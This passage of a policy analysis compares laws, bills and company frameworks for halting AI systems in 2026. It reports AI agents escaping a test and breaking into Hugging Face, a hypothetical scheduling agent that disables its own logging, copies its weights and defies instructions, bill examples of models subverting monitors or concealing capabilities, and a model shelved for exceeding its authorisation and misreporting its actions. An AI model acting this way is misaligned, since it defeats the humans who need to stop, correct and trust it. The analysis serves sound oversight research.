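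Article 35, a temporary provision, lets the Vietnamese authorities act before an incident. They can suspend a system that was already running when the law took effect if they judge that it poses a risk of serious harm. The transition period lasts 12 months for most systems and 18 months for those in healthcare, education and finance, so this power will lapse during 2027 unless Vietnam extends it.

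**China.** The 2026 measures on human-like interactive services took effect in July. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and to keep the relevant records. It is the only provision Perez found in force that specifies anything a company must preserve when it stops. Regulators can also suspend a service, or order its closure if the provider refuses to make corrections. The measures cover consumer services that imitate human interaction, but not the underlying model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly concern information control. They require a provider to stop generating and transmitting illegal content, and allow regulators to suspend a service in serious cases.

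**International texts.** The OECD's AI Principles recommend mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair and safely decommission AI systems. Governments that adhere to the principles are not legally bound to require these mechanisms. According to Perez, neither the Council of Europe's convention nor the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct has a halting provision.

### Who judges the trigger

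Under these laws, the regulated company usually decides whether the conditions for a stop have been met. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger. Under Article 26(5), the deployer decides whether it has reason to suspect a risk, relying on instructions the provider wrote. Under the EU Code, the developer decides whether its own model is acceptable. Both may lose money by stopping. People outside these companies have little say. Someone who believes a system has broken the rules can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

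Perez identifies only two risk triggers that are independent of the company, Korea's imminent harm and Vietnam's temporary power, and says the others require an authority to find a breach. This seems too harsh on the EU, because Article 82 applies to systems that comply with the Act, and the authority judges whether they are dangerous. Article 93(1)(c) also leaves the decision to the Commission. A more persuasive criticism is that the authority and the Commission will often depend on the company for the facts.

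The missing definition of "safe state" causes a practical problem with agents. For example, shutting down the invoice-paying agent's program would halt the system but not the evening transfer. Perez argues that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on where people intervened and what they preserved, and no law in the survey addresses this.

No public authority may stop a system itself under the EU AI Act. Authorities send orders to companies, and companies send notices to authorities and to one another. A provider usually has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only ten if someone has died and two for the most serious categories. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. Responsibility can also move away from the company that controls the system. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider, even if the original developer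 still runs the model. The developer must then cooperate with the new provider on certifying the system, but the Act does not mention helping to stop it.

### The case for leaving the detail to others

The best defence of the Act is that it covers very different systems, so a single legal definition of a safe state would probably be too vague to help or wrong for some of them. For a medical device, a safe state may mean continuing to deliver a drug at a fixed rate, while for a hiring system it may mean switching off. Engineers can write a separate standard for each kind of product and revise it much faster than the EU can amend a law. The EU makes part of this argument in the 2026 amendment, describing standards as a source of "practical and reliable technical solutions". It also favours letting providers design monitoring that suits their own organisation.

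A similar argument supports leaving the first decision to the deployer. Its staff are on site, know what a sudden halt would disrupt, and can act before a regulator has heard of the problem. Article 26(5) deliberately sets a low threshold. A deployer needs only a reason to consider that there may be a risk, whereas a public authority would normally have to evaluate the system first. Giving regulators a remote switch for thousands of hospitals, banks and factories would also attract attackers, and officials might use it without understanding the consequences.

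These are good reasons to keep the engineering of a safe state out of the statute, but weaker reasons to omit who may order a halt, who confirms it, and which records must be preserved. Korea's law specifies an external trigger without prescribing any technology, and China's requires companies to keep records without dictating how they design their systems. The argument about local knowledge also depends on the deployer understanding what it is stopping, which is doubtful for a superintelligent agent whose work is spread across several firms' servers.

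A provider also cannot use the defence until the standards exist. The EU gave their lateness as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and the European standard on human oversight described in the previous section was still a draft in July 2026. Until the standards are ready, a provider can use the definition in ISO/IEC TS 8200 to work out what a "safe state" means for its product, but the AI Act does not require it to.

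## Shutdown duties in American bills

Three American texts describe how a halt would work in more detail than most of the laws in the previous section: a Californian bill from 2024, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, and a draft that Anthropic circulated to congressional offices in the autumn of 2026. None has become law, but they are still the most useful drafts available to anyone writing an international rule, because their drafters had to decide which copies of a model to cover and how much a government must prove before anyone has to stop one.

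### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually known as SB 1047, mainly covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. The bill required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train such a model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model, and all its "derivatives" where the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, such as agents. Because the duty began before training, it would have applied even to models the developer never sold, which the EU's AI Act generally does not cover.

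The bill also required the developer to write a safety protocol detailing the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets, and give the state's Attorney General the full version on request. The bill set no minimum for the shutdown conditions, so they could have differed widely between cautious and reckless companies. But a developer had to implement its protocol as written, so it would have broken the law by ignoring its own conditions. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. The developer could still have loosened the conditions in advance, as long as it published the change within 30 days.

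When carrying out a full shutdown, the developer had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This is a weak version of the engineers' safe state, because the bill did not require the hospitals and power companies that relied on the model to keep a backup.

SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. The duty would have applied only when the customer was using enough computing to train a covered model. Running a single copy of a model takes far less, so the duty would not have covered a customer doing only that.

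No official could have ordered a halt directly, but the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking the law and asked the court for an injunction. If the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also have been liable for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

### The veto and the open-weight dispute

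Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 without mentioning the shutdown duty. He mainly objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules better grounded in evidence.

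Because advanced capabilities become cheaper every year, the point about smaller models is a good reason to cover more models, but Newsom's veto left California covering none. The complaint about basic functions is weaker against a shutdown duty than against the rest of the bill, because a developer running a model on its own servers can usually stop it already. Senator Wiener, the bill's author, replied that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers. His next bill, SB 53, was narrower and became law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that it would force companies to be transparent about how they test for catastrophic risks.

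A separate dispute concerned open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall published weights, so a duty to shut down every copy would in effect have banned publishing them. Limiting the duty to copies "controlled by a developer" removed this problem but also exempted the copies that would be hardest to stop.

SB 1047 dealt with those copies earlier, by barring a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In testing, the developer also had to consider what other people might do by modifying the model. An international rule would probably need a similar check before an open-weight model is published, because that is the developer's last chance to intervene, though supporters of open publication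 could reasonably object that no developer can foresee every modification.

The definition of a derivative also seems to contain a drafting error. It covered a fine-tuned copy (one given further training) only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A developer could have argued that a cheaply fine-tuned version of its own model was exempt from the shutdown duty, unless someone had combined that version with other software.

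### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the authority to halt AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, though the text Lieu posted is dated eight days before that disclosure.

The bill would cover a company only if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, offers that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that built a superintelligent model but sold nothing would be exempt. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could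 close this gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill would require it to do within 90 days and every year afterwards.

Which models meet the $100 million threshold could also change with computing prices. If cloud prices halved, computing that once cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and a model could cease to be covered without becoming any less capable. SB 1047 avoided this by using prices at the start of training. The Kill Switch Act would leave the valuation to the Secretary.

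**The four capabilities.** A covered company would have to be able to:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- "shut down" the technology

The bill does not define the last of these or explain how it differs from the first two. It also does not mention stopping a training run, which SB 1047 covered explicitly. When writing the rules, CISA would have to consider a graduated approach, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving the operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but it would not have to require backups.

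**The trigger.** The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction would count, as would a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. So would unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage. The remaining ground is a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples:

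- disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context
- changing operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

This is a much lower bar than the EU Code's definition of loss of control, so officials could act while the operators were still in charge and before anyone was hurt. But the definition has no minimum severity. A coding agent that switched off a safety check to finish a task faster might qualify, and the main limit on the Secretary's response would be that it had to be proportionate. For an international rule, the four examples are more useful than the definition itself, because it is much easier for inspectors to establish that a system reached its own weights than to establish what its goal was.

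None of this applies during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exception is sensible, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. But OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in happened during "an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lawyers could argue over whether the exception still applies once the agent has left the controlled environment. A better rule would end the exception as soon as the system affects anything outside that environment.

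After the order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its operation), warn users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent requirement for confirmation or verification. Preserving the weights protects the evidence, but it also leaves a dangerous model intact, and the bill has no specific rule on how the company should guard it.

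The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model, so it would leave the same gap that Perez found in existing laws.

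**Penalties.** A company could owe up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including by disobeying an order. A company that earned $20 billion a year from its models, or about $55 million a day, could pay the maximum and still keep almost two-thirds of that revenue. The Attorney General could also take a company to court, which would probably be a stronger deterrent.

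The law would also treat a violation as never having happened if a technical defect caused it and the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period makes sense for a fault that engineers find in a drill, but read literally, it would also excuse the failure of a kill switch in a real emergency.

### Support and prospects

The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026 and does not appear to have advanced as of early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists five supporters: the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Named opponents are harder to find, but TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes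 Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that a shutdown could interrupt businesses that rely on the model.

Congressional leaders have put more effort into another bill, a proposal by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune that Semafor described as the only one with a realistic chance before 2027. Newsquawk, relaying a report by Punchbowl, attributed a delay in the proposal to disagreements with Anthropic, including one over giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

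### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The company's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, showed how narrow that authority might be. The draft uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and a $500 million revenue test, according to Rijo (2026) in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

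Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to halt a model. It would have to persuade the court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court could then block the model for 45 days.

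Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that these conditions would make a dangerous model very hard to stop. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would also have to consider how a halt might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

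The draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, and Hashim reported that it would bar state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. Cimino said that the government would keep its national security powers and export controls, and promised to make clearer that states could regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model.

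Cimino mainly argued that a power to halt models is "substantial" and needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry, because in June the government had used export controls to force it to withdraw Fable 5. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called that order "standardless". Cimino wanted courts to act quickly, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He said the damage thresholds came from existing California law.

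Mowshowitz replied that those dangers are ordinary, but a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent, so the government should halt the model first and argue in court afterwards. Even in workplace safety, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

The department would have to prove a prediction about a system that only the developer can fully inspect. This is a more serious problem than delay, since involving a court need not be slow. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would need no licence and the developer could pay them. The rival U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also introduced in July, would license them. An international rule could keep the court but let an authority first order a halt of a few days, then require it to persuade a judge before extending the halt. This would limit political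 abuse without delaying the initial halt until the risk is proved.

### One incident under the three texts

Suppose a company earns $4 billion a year from a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and $300 million to train. Several railways use it in an agent that schedules freight trains. On Monday, engineers discover that the agent has disabled some of its own logging and copied its weights to a small server rented from another firm. On Wednesday, a schedule change the agent made against instructions derails a train, killing 12 people and doing $150 million of damage. On Friday, investigators find that it has planned similar changes for trains carrying chlorine through cities that weekend, which could kill hundreds.

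| Evidence | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: disabled logs and copied weights | Requires a halt if the developer's protocol lists such an event | Permits the Secretary to order a halt | Probably fails to reach a halt, because no harm on the required scale is imminent |
| Wednesday: 12 deaths and $150 million of damage | Requires a halt on the same condition | Permits an order, now on a further ground | Probably still fails, because past harm is not enough |
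| Friday: hundreds of people at risk | Probably requires the developer to withdraw the model because of the unreasonable risk | Permits an order | Permits a court to block the model if Commerce asks |

In the four days between Monday and Friday, the 1,000 agents in the earlier example of a slow halt would take about 346 million actions. The Kill Switch Act has the earliest trigger for a government order, but it never requires the Secretary to issue one. SB 1047 is the only one of the three that could require anyone to halt the model, and until Friday that would probably depend on what the developer had written in its protocol.

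None of the three would reliably shut down the copy on the rented server. SB 1047's full shutdown does not cover it because the developer does not control it, and the server is too small to trigger the duty on cloud companies. The Kill Switch Act does not limit the shutdown duty to copies that the company controls, so the Secretary could order the company to do something impossible. The Secretary could send the order to the firm that owns the server only if that firm also met the bill's three conditions. The same difficulty would arise if a covered company had published its weights. CISA would have to consider how companies release weights when it updated the definitions, but the bill does not settle the question. A court order under Anthropic's draft might stop the developer from offering the model, but it would not switch off the copy.

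An international rule could let the halting authority send its order to the owner of any machine, however small, but somebody would still have to find the copy. Cloud companies do not normally know which model a customer is running, and checking would mean inspecting the private work of customers who have done nothing wrong.

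## Stopping points during development: the Seoul commitments and company frameworks

A dangerous model is easiest to stop while it is still on its developer's own computers, because nobody has to search rented servers for copies and no railway depends on it yet. The rules for this stage are mostly promises by AI companies, since the EU's AI Act largely exempts development and none of the three American texts has become law.

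### Four points before release

The earliest intervention point is before a training run. A halt at this point means there is no model that could be stolen or escape, but also none to test, so the developer has to rely on forecasts, tests of smaller models and the state of its own security.

The next stopping point comes before internal use, when the weights exist and staff want to run the model as an agent on the company's own code and servers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" at this point. Staff may not use the model until it passes this evaluation of its alignment, the degree to which it pursues what its developer intended. The evaluation itself carries risk because it requires running the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, escaped during a test.

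The third stopping point, before deployment to customers, gets the most news coverage. It offers limited protection against loss of control, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model internally for months without releasing it to the public.

A company can also stop before a model helps to build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, as they delegate more of the work to AI. A model that could design and develop its successor without people would be capable of full recursive self-improvement. It might start building the next model before people had finished examining it, and the new model could inherit faults they would have caught. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic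 urged AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case recursive self-improvement began.

### From a test result to a decision

Companies try to tie stopping points to evidence by setting capability thresholds. A company describes an ability that would make severe harm possible, chooses tests for it, and lists the safeguards a model with that ability must have. If the tests show that a model has the ability and the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to stop until the safeguards are ready.

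A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Evaluators can only estimate this ability from a sample of attempts. If a model attacks 20 such systems and fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that upper limit to 1%, evaluators would need about 300 attempts with no successes.

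In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, then an unreleased model, because it could not "rule out Critical capability level". That trigger requires much less proof than Anthropic's draft bill, under which a government would have to prove imminent danger in court. This lower standard will sometimes delay a harmless model, but a delay before release does far less harm than shutting down a service that hospitals already use.

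### The promise made in Seoul

Sixteen companies made the broadest commitment to stop during development when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, along with companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates.

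Each company promised to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. If mitigations could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The promise not to develop is unusual because, read literally, it applies to training and internal use, which most of the laws in the earlier sections do not cover.

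But each company decides which risks it finds intolerable. One could set its threshold at a model that helps an expert build a biological weapon, and another at a model that lets a novice do so, and both would keep the promise. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Until such thresholds exist, a company can change its own if it finds them too restrictive.

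### How the frameworks differ

The companies' frameworks set out procedures for carrying out the Seoul commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development of its Astra model until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company also conducts this review before large-scale internal use.

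Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a narrower promise to delay, which depends partly on whether it considers itself ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

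A reasonable argument for such exceptions is that one company's restraint does little good if customers can get the same dangerous capability elsewhere. But if every company had such an exception, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them. The exceptions make more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival has already released a model that helps hackers, releasing a second may matter less, but a company's uncontrolled agents are no safer because a rival has them too.

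Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026) would require the company's models to accept being shut down, which would be useful at every intervention point. The draft does not specify when Microsoft should order a shutdown, and the company would still have to train its models to comply and check whether they do.

### Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra show how such clauses work in practice. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the changes the company made during the pause, including stronger isolation, tighter network controls and more monitoring. Smaller-scale work then resumed under stricter controls.

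OpenAI held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm rewards its successes. In August its largest planned run was still on hold while it carried out smaller runs and safety evaluations, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. On 28 August, a little over five weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI restarted the large run it had paused.

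Astra had not taken part in the break-in, but its own test results gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down. The company announced on 7 August that it would delay the release and scale up testing and security. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to act if it felt that "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Compared with a capability threshold, this test leaves more to the judgement of whoever is in charge.

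By 18 August OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explained that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. Old rules may well need revision when the situation they were written for arrives, but OpenAI was revising a rule that was delaying one of its products, and no outside body had to approve the new version.

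OpenAI later launched the model as GPT-6 Astra and confirmed that it met the Critical threshold. By then the company had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, encrypted the saved copies of the model, and begun monitoring everything such models do, including their written reasoning. Reaching the highest threshold therefore led to a delay and more safeguards before release. The release is consistent with the Seoul promise only if the safeguards work, and OpenAI again decided whether they did.

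On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and the other of how it reported the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

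This is the clearest public case of a test result stopping a release. The two evaluations were well chosen, because people cannot supervise an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did. Stopping cost OpenAI relatively little, since it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It would be harder to stop the release of a model that failed the same evaluations but was far ahead of every competitor's.

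### Anthropic's delays

That August, Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own models, saying that the most capable ones needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies could have been right, since they were judging different models, but outsiders had little means of checking.

In November Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. It had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). These delays came at the first three of the four intervention points.

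Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay to pre-training, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Finding so many is a good argument for the delay, since on its original schedule the company would probably have begun training a more powerful model with many of them unfixed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. It is better to act before an incident than after one, but if the company doesn't state what triggered a delay, outsiders cannot predict when it would delay again and have no clear basis for objecting if it doesn't.

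### The call for pacing

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter calling for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Perez counts 1,293 signatories, among them Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg. They wanted a way to slow down in place before anyone needed it, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

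In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The essay distinguishes pacing from halting. Under pacing, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

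Under the plan, each company would first give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

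Amodei accepts the objection that extra time is worthless unless someone uses it well. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers can now study those behaviours directly, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Perez argues that pacing leaves open how to stop a system already in operation. The evaluators, for example, would verify that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help to assess alignment, but their tasks do not include ordering a halt.

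### The 60 to 90 day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier, which includes a government power to block risky training. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

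Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how much time this would add if six more generations of models came between the start of runaway self-improvement and the loss of human control. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. On the same assumption, the proposed legal minimum would add between 360 and 540 days.

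Both figures assume that research stops during the wait, as Häggström acknowledges. In fact staff could carry on with the older models. If a new model would make research *s* times faster than the tools it replaces, a wait of *N* days delays progress by

*N* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

If the new model doubles the speed of research, the 14-day wait delays research by 7 days and the 90-day wait by 45. If it made research ten times faster, the delays would be about 13 and 81 days. The rule therefore has more effect as self-improvement becomes more dangerous, which is an advantage over a fixed limit, such as one on the size of training runs. METR, the organisation evaluating Anthropic, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding compares AI help with no AI help. Replacing one model with the next probably brings a smaller gain, so a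 14-day wait today would probably delay research by less than a week.

A wait mainly gives evaluators time to find a reason to stop. Two weeks may be enough to repeat a standard set of tests but seems short for investigating a surprising result. Under the current wording, a company could also avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, none "significantly greater" than the last, or by using an unfinished version of a model for research before its training officially ended. Embedded evaluators could catch both tactics if they could see how staff were using the models.

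### Companies as their own judges

The companies' commitments also rely on self-judging triggers, the weakness that Perez found in most of the laws. Amodei admits part of this problem in a line about Anthropic's long risk reports, which Ball (2026) quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators, which is a good answer to the problem of evidence, but the company would still make the decision.

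The federal government has so far mostly encouraged this arrangement. In August 2026 it agreed a voluntary framework for frontier models with the largest companies but kept its rulebook private, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord concerns AI in general, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for the technology, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.

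Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards, and that the White House was considering making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits are useful because they can show that a company ignored its own threshold, but the Accord does not say who would then stop the model.

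### Waiting for competitors

Häggström objects most strongly to the gap between the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone and the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted alone. In Häggström's view, a company that might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its competitors do. Häggström is among those who want the leading companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger.

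Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and careful companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, since recruits and customers reward such practices. There is some evidence for this. When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, Altman committed OpenAI to them the same day.

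However, a company gives up much less by using evaluators than by halting, so the adoption of evaluators is little evidence of whether rivals would copy a halt. Mowshowitz (2026) also points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which makes the others race too. Anthropic's idea of good practice would have to be good enough to justify that, and Mowshowitz thinks it is "woefully inadequate".

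Competition among American companies explains the 14 days better than the argument about authoritarian states does. Amodei also thinks the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and he recommends the longer wait on that basis. The Straits Times attributed the shorter wait to the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models for their investors, and Anthropic had listed its shares that month. A law could remove much of this pressure by making every American company wait equally long.

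### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that such a law would mainly serve the companies asking for it. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation in its favor, for example by supporting rules that large firms can afford to follow but newcomers cannot. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, and Amodei acknowledges that the company has drawn this charge by supporting regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

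The suspicion is reasonable. The largest companies helped settle the private framework in August, and smaller ones were unhappy about it. Audits and embedded evaluators would also take up a larger share of a small laboratory's budget.

Amodei responds that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. A company seeking protection from regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. But the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would have overridden some state powers, so the legislation it lobbies for will be better evidence of its aims than the essays.

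The charge that Anthropic wants to keep its rivals out also fits some of the proposals better than others. It fits the waiting period poorly. That rule applies to models well ahead of existing ones, so it would slow the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up.

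## Two stops carried out in the summer of 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two new models, and the company withdrew the models for all users. A month later Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, shut out the OpenAI agents that had escaped from their test. Perez points out that neither stop relied on a law written for AI. The government used export controls, and Hugging Face had only its own defences.

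Stops of any kind seem to be uncommon. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and about 80% of the incidents involved no stop. For the two stops in this section, the companies published times for much of what happened, so readers can see where the delays were.

### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

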